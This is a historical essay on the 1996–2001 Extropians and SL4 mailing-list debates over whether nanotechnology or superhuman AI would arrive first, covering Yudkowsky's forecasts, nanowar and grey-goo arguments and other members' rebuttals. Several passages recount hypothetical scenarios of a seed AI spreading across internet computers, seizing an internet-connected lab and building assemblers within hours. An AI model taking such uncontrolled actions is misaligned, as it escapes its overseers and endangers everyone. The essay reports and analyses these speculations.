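# Nanotechnology or AI first? Yudkowsky's debate on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

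## What were the two technologies, and who was arguing about them?

From about 1996 until the early 2000s, members of two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over which of two technologies would arrive first. One was molecular nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The other was artificial intelligence smarter than any human. Some members thought that either technology could remake the world, or kill everyone in it, within weeks of its arrival, so the order seemed to matter a great deal. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *The Plan to Singularity*, his programme for building such an AI.

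Eliezer Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time. He had written the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates that version to November 1996. He had since written a technical proposal, *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The physicist Richard Feynman sketched the idea in a 1959 lecture, and the engineer Eric Drexler turned it into a programme in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler's scheme depends on the assembler, a molecular machine that can build other structures to atomic precision. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, singled the assembler out as the field's critical threshold, because the first one can build more assemblers. (Dan Clemmensen later believed he had lost this essay. The novelist Damien Broderick had kept a copy, and reposted it to SL4 in January 2002.)

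Copying makes the technology fast. One assembler builds a second, the two build two more, and the population doubles each round. Forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion, which would take less than two days if each round took an hour. Copying also makes the technology cheap. However much time and money the first assembler took, the remaining costs are raw material, energy and a design. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) repeats a claim from a book Drexler co-wrote that assemblers could make any product for no more than the price of wood. The comparison fits because wood is also made by self-copying molecular machinery, in the form of cells.

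The dangers come from the same arithmetic. "Grey goo" means runaway self-copying machines that consume the living world. Joy quotes Drexler's description of tough artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen, outcompete the real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People usually imagined grey goo as a laboratory accident, and by 2000 nanotechnologists thought they knew how to prevent it. One method was the "broadcast architecture", in which the machines carry no complete instructions and stop working when a central computer stops sending instructions to them. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the topics list for a meeting that May, states that such designs can effectively eliminate accidental grey goo.

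Built-in safeguards would not stop someone who wanted a weapon. Joy points out that an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because a designer could make the devices strike only one region, or only people with certain genes. Members of the lists called war with such weapons "nanowar", and it worried Yudkowsky more than grey goo did. The blurb for a session on nanoweapons in the Foresight topics list describes a hypothetical war in which nothing seems to happen for a week, and then "everyone on the losing side will suddenly disappear".

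Drexler's proposed defence was the active shield, a standing system of machines that finds and destroys hostile replicators. It has to be in place beforehand because replicators that double every few hours leave no time to design a response. The same topics list concedes that the countermeasures need advance preparation and make heavy use of nanotechnology. The idea had become a stock reply on the Extropians list. In a post of 31 August 1999, Yudkowsky complained that when he raised the military uses of nanotechnology, people repeated the words "active shields" as if they were a "magic cure".

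### The Singularity, seed AI and uploading

The word "Singularity" reached the lists from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and list members did not all mean the same thing by it. Clemmensen started from mathematics, where the function 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value goes to infinity. He applied the term to technical progress, whose curve would steepen so sharply at some threshold that everything knowable would become known within a short time. He admitted that this was an analogy and that the curve would not really reach infinity. Yudkowsky used an older and narrower definition, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. His definition matters here because the creation of a mind is an event that can come before or after another, unlike a steepening curve. List members called a being of vastly superhuman intelligence a "Power", whether it had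 started as a program or as a person.

Yudkowsky's candidate for bringing about the Singularity was a seed AI, a program that begins below human level but can redesign itself. Each improved version is a better designer and so produces a further improvement, until the program is far more capable than its makers. He expected a machine to be good at this because people are bad at it. Humans have a visual cortex for seeing but no "codic cortex" for reading and writing code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter placing one pixel at a time. An AI could have a sense for code, the material it was made of. He thought the nearest thing to a working example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done promising work in game-playing and computer chip design.

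Eurisko also showed how the process might stall, since it could not program new domains for itself. *Singularity Analysis*, an essay of the period, describes a seed AI's growth as an interaction of intelligence, efficiency and power, and allows that growth could stop, quite possibly at human level. Many list members doubted the runaway story altogether. In the August 1999 exchange, the programmer Hal Finney told Yudkowsky as much, citing the economist Robin Hanson's point that nobody knows how quickly the difficulty of increasing intelligence grows as a mind gets smarter. Going from an IQ of 400 to 800 might be easier than going from 200 to 400, or harder. Yudkowsky agreed that this was unknown, but thought there were still grounds for judging one outcome more likely than another.

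A seed AI's goals were a separate matter. By 2001, Yudkowsky was using the term "Friendly AI" for a seed AI designed to be benevolent and to stay that way.

Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. The usual proposal was to take a brain apart, or scan it in extreme detail, and record every cell, its state and its connections. A computer would then run a model of the whole brain. The attraction is that people would need to understand only how single cells behave, not how intelligence works. The result would be a person of ordinary ability in software, who could then become more than human by moving to a faster processor or editing the copy.

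Nanotechnology was a rival to seed AI partly because it was another route to machine intelligence. According to the notes for Foresight's session on robotics, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the processing capacity of the retina to estimate that a human-level mind needs about 10^14 operations per second, while others put the figure at 10^17 or more. Computers built by nanotechnology would exceed both figures, so the disagreement hardly mattered to anyone who expected assemblers. Nanotechnology would also, according to the notes, provide new ways of measuring activity in living brains, whose methods programmers could then copy. An assembler would therefore supply hardware for AI and, very likely, the scanning tools for uploading.

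AI could also lead to nanotechnology. Clemmensen described a software mind that spends its first few hours optimising itself across the computers of the internet. It then buys control of suitable companies and orders new machine tools, which would take a human-level planner three weeks at most, before building assemblers. Yudkowsky's scenario, in a post of 30 August 1999, required only a planetary network, some seed AI code and a laboratory left connected to the internet at Zyvex, a Texas company that was trying to build an assembler. Then, he wrote, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic".

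Clemmensen listed other routes. He did not see how genetic engineering could produce cleverer people quickly, and he thought the case for brain implants unproven. His favourite was a close partnership between people and computers, which required no breakthrough in the science of the mind. He also observed that whichever technology produced a superhuman intelligence first, that intelligence could then develop the others on his list, and to humans they might all seem to arrive together.

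### The two lists

The Extropians were a movement of technological optimists, mostly American and mostly libertarian, who wanted to use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described them as a mixture of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, cryonics and comic books, with their own T-shirts and a special handshake. The philosopher Max More started their magazine in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute two years later.

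The list probably started in 1991. *Extropy Institute information*, an information sheet by More (1997), gives that year, as does the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. In a post of 16 June 1999, More gave the date as "1991 or 1992", but he was writing from memory, so the sheet is better evidence.

Yudkowsky had thought the list began in 1996, but another member, Harvey Newstrom, corrected him. Newstrom explained that the list was once open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to anyone else, and that the early years were not in the archive. In a post the same day, Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More, trying to calm him down, replied that he had practically all of the missing material. The public never got those early years, though, so a debate that seems to begin around 1996 may have started earlier, in posts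 that outsiders can't read.

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 surviving messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. It names Drexler, Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky among the notable members, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Members discussed cryonics, Mars, tax and morality as well as nanotechnology.

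Yudkowsky admired the Extropians list but found it exasperating. In April 1999 he set up a smaller list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, and he decided who could join. In his announcement on 5 April, he complained that Extropians had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list's rules excluded debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle, which people could still have on Extropians.

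SL4 followed on 6 February 2000, the date of its first message in Rice's timeline. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale devised by Yudkowsky that puts nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI at level three and the Singularity at level four. In a post of October 2000, he explained that the scale was meant to measure what a person could take in stride, and complained that nearly everyone used it for what they found fascinating. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a member's memoir, describes SL4 as a split from Extropians for people who wanted to discuss the most shocking material coherently. Clemmensen and Broderick both posted on SL4. The list was moderated, and in a post of 8 February 2002 Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one. An argument about first principles that could run for weeks on Extropians might get little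 time on SL4.

### Foresight, Zyvex and the spring of 2000

Drexler had started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate, the title Foresight gave its paying supporters. Foresight published his shock levels on its website, in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, and advised that careful wording could move people up the scale. Zyvex was a company that had opened in 1997 with the stated goal of building the assembler. It employed Ralph Merkle, who had co-invented public-key cryptography and become one of the leading theorists of nanotechnology.

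The existence of such a company was one reason to think an assembler might be close. Merkle's review of the past year's breakthroughs, scheduled for May 2000, included a Zyvex design for a limited form of replication with MEMS parts. MEMS are tiny machines made by the methods of the chip industry, but they are enormous compared with a molecule, so the design was progress towards replication but not towards atomic precision. Joy had a different reason. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy had believed for a decade, on the word of other physicists, that nanotechnology might never work, but he now thought the enabling breakthrough for assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". The inference is loose, since a molecular switch does not build anything. It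 rested largely on the expectation that profits from molecular circuits would draw investment into the whole field.

Joy's opinion carried weight because he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He first raised his worries in a short talk in October 1999, later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The full article ran in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In it, Joy treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as a single danger, because their products can copy themselves and a small group could use the technologies without rare materials or large facilities. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

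The *Washington Post* reported on the article on 12 March, before it was on the web, and an SL4 subscriber pasted the whole report into the list that day. Greg A, the head of a software firm, replied on 2 April 2000 and offered his firm's technology as the solution. The day before, Joy had been due to appear at Stanford with Kurzweil, Moravec and Merkle, at a symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity. *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, a notice that the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded, lists all four among the speakers.

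Foresight also had to respond to Joy's article. Its members had been drafting safety guidelines for nanotechnology since a workshop in February 1999, and they were still debating whether the text was fit for wide publication when the article came out. They had the guidelines reviewed and revised, and planned to revise them again after a workshop in May and then publish them on the web.

The Foresight Institute held its spring gathering, "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity", in Palo Alto on 19–21 May 2000. John Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, forwarded the announcement to the Extropians list, lamented that he couldn't afford to go, and hoped that those who did, "like Eliezer", would report back. *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), Foresight's page of participants, names Drexler, Merkle, Joy and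 the open-source advocate Eric Raymond. The sessions covered most of what the mailing lists had been arguing about, from nanoweapons to uploading ("If you can't beat 'em, join 'em"). For the session on runaway AI, participants were to assume that human-level AI was likely within 5 to 30 years. Merkle's session on safe nanotechnology put the need for countermeasures against nanoweapons "a few decades away".

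## Why did Yudkowsky think AI had to come before nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology sooner than Merkle's "few decades". By the time of the Palo Alto meeting, he gave it an even chance of arriving by 2010, and he thought a war fought with it would probably kill most people on Earth. A few years earlier, he had expected the Singularity to come first.

### How the forecast changed

In *Nanotechnology*, a November 1996 open letter to someone *Fortune* had interviewed on the subject, Yudkowsky (1996) put the Singularity at about 2025. He took the human brain to need 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day to manage 10^12. Closing that gap of 100,000 times would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, which leads to 2021. He assumed that computers would then do the research and double in power every 18 months of their own subjective time. The next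 doubling would take 18 calendar months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, and the whole series would add up to three years. He also called these arguments "totally implausible", partly because a dish of bacteria never does outgrow the world.

The letter gave no date for nanotechnology and predicted only that merely human minds would be gone before nanotechnology became as familiar as in the novel *The Diamond Age*. That could be true even if someone built the first assembler years before the first AI. So the later reversal was partly a change of question, from when nanotechnology would be commonplace to when somebody could first make a weapon with it.

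Nanotechnological weapons became a main topic in August 1997, when Yudkowsky argued with Anders Sandberg, a list member with a background in neuroscience, over whether a city could have an immune system against hostile replicators. Sandberg proposed sealed compartments with diamond walls, and mass-produced "antibodies" to gum up the attackers. Yudkowsky replied on 28 August that if "black goo", his name for replicators designed to destroy, could destroy one cell of a defence, it could do the same to the rest, unless the defenders rebuilt faster than they lost ground. A city surrounded by goo would have far less material than the goo, he argued, so it would run out first even if both sides lost equal amounts.

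He also expected the goo to have nuclear weapons. Sandberg guessed that replicators would need about a week to gather the uranium for one bomb, sifting some 7,000 tonnes of rock. His own figures for uranium in the Earth's crust imply nearly 700,000 tonnes, so the task would be harder than he guessed. When Sandberg asked where the energy for conventional explosives would come from, Yudkowsky suggested a few million square miles of solar power satellites.

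At this stage Yudkowsky was still unsure that attack would win. He granted that keeping a mass of machines inert might be easier than keeping it active, which would favour the defence, and told Sandberg that he was debating the point, not asserting it. By 5 January 1999 he had stopped hedging. He told another member, Billy Brown, that active shields might cope with malfunctioning assemblers but were "a pipe dream" as a defence against military goo.

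In 1997, Yudkowsky proposed a remedy that did not involve AI. In *NANO* (Yudkowsky 1997), someone trustworthy, such as Drexler, would develop nanotechnology in a hidden laboratory and disable the world's nuclear weapons before telling anyone. He would then launch every city into space as a separate colony, at least 10 million miles from Earth and 100,000 miles from its neighbours. Only after that would he release the technology and give up power. Goo could not grow into a sea in space because it would have too little material to consume. Yudkowsky acknowledged weaknesses in the plan, including that one colony might be able to destroy a thousand others in a first strike and that one man could hardly design all this alone.

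In a post of 31 August 1997, Clemmensen argued that there would not be enough time to design a defence against "evil goo", so the only solution was to bring about the Singularity before anyone could design such a weapon. He wanted designs for nanotechnological computers to be ready before the first assembler, so that a superhuman intelligence could emerge on them in time. He did not propose to bring about the Singularity before nanotechnology itself.

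By January 1999, Yudkowsky had come to believe that AI had to come first. He did not explain the change in any single post, but two things had happened since the argument with Sandberg. Zyvex had opened, and he told Brown that he could not ask for more time "because Zyvex won't wait". He had also read *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, and called it the only halfway sane analysis he had seen.

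In *Major Technologies*, written the same day as the reply to Brown, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology a "wild card" that might arrive at any time, and said that humanity's main hope was a "quick kill" through AI. He expected everything to be over, one way or the other, by about 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest. In March he gave separate dates for AI and nanowar, which survive in a reply by den Otter, a member who wanted to upload himself before anyone built an AI. His most realistic estimate was that seed AI would succeed in 2020 and nanowar would come before 2015. On the most optimistic view, the AI could be ready in 2006, but nanowar could come as early as 2003. Nanowar came before AI in both comparisons, and he put humanity's chances at 30% at most.

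| Written | Superhuman AI | Nanotechnology | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | about 2025 | no date, but not yet familiar by then | no date |
| March 1999 | 2020 (earliest 2006) | nanowar before 2015 (earliest 2003) | first human Power 2040 (earliest 2025) |
| July 1999 | 2020 | 2015 | 2040, or 2060 for the average person |
| January 2000 | 2020 | 2010 or earlier, revised from 2012 | 2040, or 2060 for everyone |

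The AI date hardly moves in these years. The nanotechnology date is the one that comes closer. (Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".)

### Dates as deadlines

The figures Yudkowsky posted on 23 July 1999, and those in *The Plan to Singularity* six months later, are in what he called CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time. A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its then-current rate and none of the rival technologies came first. The AI date of 2020 therefore applies only if nobody has nanocomputers, and the uploading date of 2040 only if nobody has assemblers. If assemblers arrived in 2010, neither date would apply any longer.

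He built the nanotechnology figure by interpolating between experts' guesses. In 1995 *Wired* had quoted Drexler as predicting that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. Yudkowsky turned this into a curve, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and the 50% point at 2012. He then moved the 50% point to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large announced investments. Elsewhere in the Plan he feared that the deadline might be nearer 2005.

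Some of the numbers had weaker support. Yudkowsky had taken the uploading date from his memory of a paper by Merkle. Den Otter looked the paper up and found no such estimate. Yudkowsky then checked and agreed that it only proposed mapping the brain's wiring. He still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere, and 2040 is the date in the Plan.

Yudkowsky wanted CRNS dates to serve as deadlines. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a determined effort might close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he ruled it out. The Plan's target of 2005 to 2010 assumed a determined effort on AI, and his forecast without one was still 2020. His announcement of the Plan on 1 January 2000 gave the target as 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

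In *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he had already described how he hoped the race would end. A seed AI starts running on the world's spare computers on 8 January 2008 and achieves wholesale self-modification at nine in the morning. An hour later it takes over a small basement laboratory and starts building an assembler. The Singularity is complete by two in the afternoon, without any human ever having controlled nanotechnology.

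For the world in which nanotechnology won, he had a second clock, which started at the first assembler. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a post of 5 August, gives the schedule:

| Time after the first assembler | What arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Military attack goo |
| 6 months | Spaceship technology |
| 1 year | Active shields against grey goo |
| 2 years | A working lunar colony |
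| 4 years | Uploading |
| Never | Shields against military goo |

People would therefore have the weapon for nine months before they had any shield, and that shield would protect them from accidents but not from enemies. They could not escape in time either, since the lunar colony would come 21 months after the goo. If this schedule is right, careful developers could not make the period safe by working hard on defence, because they would still need the rest of the world not to attack before they could leave.

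He did not explain how he arrived at these intervals. In the Plan he supported one part of the ordering by arguing that machines able to work safely inside a human body are far more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. But he also admitted there that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through, or of how long the software for each would take. This is a serious gap, because his argument depends on a difference of nine months.

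### Why he expected a war

Even if the weapons came first, somebody would still have to use them. Yudkowsky's January 1999 reply to Brown has only a few lines arguing that somebody would, and most of the reasoning behind that argument comes from Gubrud's paper.

Gubrud argued that a country could develop nanotechnology with less visible preparation than a nuclear arsenal needs, so its rivals could not tell how far along it was. Once it had self-copying factories, it could repeatedly double its forces at very little cost. Rivals would therefore feel pressure to start a full-scale build-up before the others did. The arsenals would be secret, untested, or even "virtual", existing only as designs that a country could quickly turn into weapons.

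Gubrud and Yudkowsky both thought new weapons could give an advantage to whoever struck first. Mutual assured destruction had kept the nuclear peace because the victim of an attack would still have enough missiles to destroy the attacker. Gubrud expected new weapons to make nuclear forces vulnerable and shorten the time for decisions, until no government could be confident of its ability to retaliate. Yudkowsky made the same point about individuals in a post of 2 September 1999. People with ordinary weapons can gang up on an aggressor, which keeps the peace, but with nanotechnology the first to use force might wipe out everyone else.

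A nuclear power that sees nanotechnology coming has a reason to attack while its missiles are still effective, and Yudkowsky thought that the prospect alone might set off a nuclear war. He expected such a war to set civilisation back ten to fifty years but not to kill everyone. The survivors would then face the same race, and he guessed that they would recover the resources for nanotechnology sooner than the internet.

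In August 1999 Yudkowsky imagined the process beginning at Zyvex. The American government would confiscate the technology unless the company could keep it secret until it was strong enough to fight the government and win, which he thought unlikely. The government would then conquer the world or keep the secret, or the secret would get out and somebody would launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He was "not really sure" how it would go, but every possibility he considered seemed to end in dictatorship or nanowar.

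The faster nanotechnology developed after the first assembler, the less Yudkowsky feared it. If the first group to succeed got all the advanced applications at once, it could stop anyone else from getting the technology, and he said he would be fully in favour of Zyvex conquering the world to do this. He thought slow development was more likely, because the advanced applications would need a lot of software that nobody had written. Several powers would then be arming at the same time. For this scenario he relied on Tom McCarthy's essay *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*, which he found "inexorable" and depressing.

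Yudkowsky saw no point in trying to hold nanotechnology back. He could influence only researchers at places like Zyvex, "probably the best of all evils", and if they stopped, worse people would develop the technology first.

Gubrud's paper supports Yudkowsky's prediction of an arms race better than his prediction of doom. Gubrud expected an assembler programme to cost billions of dollars, and observed that no race had started because nobody was close. He thought several countries would probably get there at about the same time, and that nuclear weapons would keep deterring attack until nanotechnology was very refined. Yudkowsky repeated Gubrud's warning that the world was on course for war, but left out his view that arms control, inspection and collective security could in principle prevent it, given unprecedented cooperation.

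Gubrud also thought that military production fully automated by advanced AI would be just as destabilising as self-copying factories. If that is right, a race to build AI first might only replace one arms race with another. Yudkowsky answered that a self-improving AI would pass from below human level to far above it in a "sharp snap". With luck, the early versions would be too stupid to be dangerous, the late ones would be too clever for any government to control, and nothing in between would last long enough to matter. His preference for AI therefore depends on the speed of that jump at least as much as on anything about nanotechnology. He was not sure of it, and wondered in the same post whether any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier.

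### Choosing between risks

The Plan makes such choices by ordinary expected value, a method Yudkowsky called "navigation". For each action, one multiplies the probability of each possible future by its worth and adds the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. In his example, action A1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while for action A2 the chances are 20% and 45%.

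He did not finish the sum, and the answer depends on the futures he left out. They make up 20% under A1 and 35% under A2. Let the Singularity be worth 1, nanowar 0, and all other futures v:

- A1 is worth 0.50 + 0.20v.
- A2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35v.

A2, the action with less risk of war, scores higher only if v is greater than 1/3. Yudkowsky did not think a world with neither nanowar nor a Singularity could last, so he had less reason to choose A2 than someone who considered such a world fairly good. He thought life as we know it would end when "we blow ourselves up or invent better minds", which makes v roughly the chance that a still undecided world eventually turns out well. In March 1999 he estimated that chance at 30% at most. At exactly 30%, A1, the action with more risk of war, scores 0.560 and A2 scores 0.555. A1's lead grows as the estimate falls.

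Yudkowsky would not have acted on a margin like that. He said he had never used the arithmetic directly, and that navigation is the wrong tool when small changes in the model alter the advice. He took from the method the habit of asking how far an action shifts the probabilities. By that test, people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI projects even if uploading were slightly better, because the infighting would delay both and make nanowar more likely.

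A year later, Yudkowsky made an argument that did not depend on dates. On 11 January 2001, he told John Marlow, who wanted nanotechnology but not superhuman AI, that humanity would have to deal with greater-than-human intelligence sooner or later. He argued that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers, because a successful active shield "can't build a Friendly AI". A successful Friendly AI could help with nanotechnology, so humanity would face only one danger if AI came first.

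This argument is better than the one from the timetable because it favours building AI first even if active shields might work. But it assumes that an AI built first is as likely to be friendly as one built later. If people who had survived nanotechnology would have more time to work on making AI friendly, or would take more care over it, the risk from AI might fall by more than the risk that nanotechnology had added.

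Two days later Yudkowsky wrote to Marlow again and gave humanity's chance of survival as a product:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

Speed raises the first factor in the formula, but it may also lower the third. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful project has a 0.5 chance of beating nanotechnology, a 0.8 chance that Friendly AI is possible, and a 0.5 chance of getting it right. The product is 0.20. A rushed project might raise the first factor to 0.7 but lower the third to 0.3, for a product of 0.168. Rushing would increase the product only if the third factor stayed above about 0.36.

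The formula also assumes that nobody survives if nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky said this himself ("If nanotech, we're screwed"), but he had been less certain in the Plan, where he called extinction a "significant probability" and proposed survival stations in space from which survivors could go on to build an AI. If s is the chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first, the overall chance of survival in the invented example rises by 0.5s for the careful project but only 0.3s for the rushed one, so any chance of surviving nanotechnology weakens the case for rushing.

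### Brute force, from rescue to threat

Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether nanotechnology's computers would help. In *Major Technologies* he thought that a seed AI on such hardware would need months of debugging, during which someone would destroy the Earth. A year later, in the Plan, he called designing a "brute-force" seed AI for this hardware the single most effective way to prepare for nanotechnology coming first. Programmers would design the AI in advance, without running it, and it would make up for its stupidity by searching through vastly more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. The Singularity could then follow the first nanocomputers almost immediately.

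Yudkowsky still held this view on 15 March 2000, when he told someone hoping to prevent nanowar that the task was hopeless in the long run. He advised delaying the war for a couple of years after nanocomputers appeared, and getting the machines to Douglas Hofstadter, Lenat, Moravec and himself. He said he needed at least 10^17 operations per second. With 10^21 he would have a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed, and with 10^24 he could evolve a population of minds.

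By January 2001 Yudkowsky saw the same computers as a reason to fear nanotechnology. He told Marlow that building an AI on them would take "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom", and that anyone who owned one could do it. His view of what the hardware could do had not changed, but his view of crude AI had. In January 2000 he had written that humanity could not afford to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got, and on that view a crude AI was far better than none. Once he believed that survival depended on the first AI being Friendly, a machine that let anybody build one without understanding it became a second way for nanotechnology to kill everyone, even without a war.

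## What did other list members answer?

### Nanotechnology will be slow

In late 1998 Yudkowsky warned the Extropians list that if nuclear war didn't kill everyone first, grey goo would a few years later. Brown replied that he had never found grey goo plausible, because even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and people would have to design them all. He expected progress in "baby steps" until somebody removed that bottleneck, with no group ever far ahead of the rest.

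If Brown was right about the pace, AI projects had more time to finish. But he also claimed that nobody would get far ahead, and that was the situation Yudkowsky feared most, with several powers arming at once. Brown thought near-equality was a safeguard, and wrote in the same post that he would trust a large community of near-equals, who could restrain one another, over any single being with unlimited power. The two men disagreed about whether near-equals still restrain one another when the first to strike can wipe out the rest. Brown's point about the number of parts in an assembler has no bearing on that disagreement.

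In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000), a research scientist at Zyvex, used physics to calculate how quickly self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. He assumed the simplest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited it, one such machine could convert the whole biosphere in a little over two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread the machines around the world from a single release point, but an attacker who used a million release points could cut that to 40 minutes.

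Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of replicators would give off about 100 megajoules, and most of the building happens in the last few doublings. Goo that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection, would need some 20 months to finish. Faster goo would be hotter and easier to detect. He concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined. He also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort.

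Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the paper's numbers but disagreed with its conclusion. The 20 months assume that the goo tries to stay hidden until the end and that people would notice it only from rising temperatures, even if it destroyed New York. Freitas also described a hotter case that takes seven months, but Finney pointed out that this figure assumes wasteful machines. If they needed 10 megajoules per kilogram, it would take about three weeks. Finney also thought the proposed defence was far too advanced to arrive in time, since it involved nanorobots that would inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of the paper, disagreed and wrote that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots. That helps with detection, but Finney's main complaint was about what the defenders would do after they detected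 the goo.

The heat limit barely applies to weapons, because an attacker's machines would not have to consume the biosphere. Freitas himself described an attack in which machines multiply quietly to a critical number, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. In his worked example, 5 trillion microscopic machines, weighing about 40 grams in total, kill a person in one second. By the same figures, enough machines to kill everyone alive in 2000 would weigh about 250,000 tonnes, or one part in 20 million of the biosphere. Building them would release as much heat as the Earth receives from the sun in a seventh of a second. A satellite might spot a large build-up in one place, but the planet would not get noticeably warmer.

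Yudkowsky, whom Freitas had thanked for comments on a draft, answered on 14 May 2000 that even if the paper were true in every detail, it would not show a safe path to nanotechnology. He argued that the first nanoweapons to matter would be jet fighters made of diamond-like material, followed by mass launches of nuclear weapons "grown" in vats. Humanity would have to survive these before anyone could destroy the biosphere. He also doubted that military replicators would remain passive while the nets Freitas had designed swept them up. He observed that people could not secure their own computers, even though they controlled every byte.

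After this exchange, accidental goo was a weak reason to hurry. But the reply also made the threat less absolute, because Yudkowsky himself expected an ordinary nuclear war to leave survivors. His argument for extinction therefore still depended on the later, more exotic weapons, not just on jets and warheads.

### Useful nanotechnology needs AI

Fabulich (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, argued that nobody could win a race against AI "because you have to use AI to cross the ...". He observed that engineers already had computer-controlled manipulators, yet nobody could leave a pile of metal and concrete on a site and tell robots to make a skyscraper from the blueprints. Robots could not build other robots either. The first assembler would put engineers in the same position at a smaller scale, able to move the parts but not to automate the job. He expected progress at the pace of ordinary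 robotics, unless a superhuman AI solved the problem. Useful nanotechnology would therefore have to wait for AI, and uploading for nanotechnology.

Hanson agreed that progress would be gradual. He multiplied manufacturing's share of the American economy (about 17%) by physical capital's share of income (perhaps 20%) and estimated that free factory equipment would be worth about 3.5% of the economy, or roughly one year's growth. Cheaper labour, from AI or uploads, would be worth far more. But he rejected Fabulich's last step. Copies of one brain could earn so much that it might be worth spending billions to scan it with cruder tools, just as scientists had read the human genome without advanced nanotechnology.

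John Clark, another member, thought Hanson's percentage was much too low. He argued that nanotechnology would take over farming, construction and most transport, and that nobody would need plumbers if they could replace whatever broke. Hanson replied that Clark's "Nanotechnology" was much better than his own "nanotech", and joked that if Santa was giving things out, one might as well ask for the better version. He would grant a largely self-reproducing factory that worked to atomic precision and could make simple computers and machine tools, but not that someone could throw "nanodust" at the design for a bridge and tell it to build the bridge over there.

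Clark expected assembly to be easy. He wrote that atoms are cheap, that almost everything is made of about 20 kinds of them, that they can't be scratched, and that any two hydrogen atoms are identical. Workers on a car assembly line, he argued, spend much of their time forcing together parts that don't quite match, whereas a machine placing atoms could repeat the same motions every time. Fabulich answered that Drexler's designs were full of struts, bearings and levers, which can break just as large ones do. He also asked why, if identical parts were the secret, robots couldn't put up a building from beams that were identical enough. Clark then offered his best example, an embryo, which grows in the womb without any intelligence directing it.

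The embryo shows that assembly can be mindless once a good enough design exists, but not how to get the design. It also grows in a womb, where conditions are much the same every time, whereas a bridge has to fit a particular river. Chris Hibbert asked how the assemblers would know where the road should connect, how deep to sink the pillars, or how to trade the depth of the shipping channel against its width. Clark had said he didn't mind the name "Santa Claus machine", since nanotechnology would be a Doomsday Machine as well. Hibbert explained that Hanson was accusing Clark of believing in magic, and didn't care whether the magic was white or black. Hanson accepted that clever design could replace some of the intelligence needed for assembly, but nobody on the list knew how far this could go or what it would cost.

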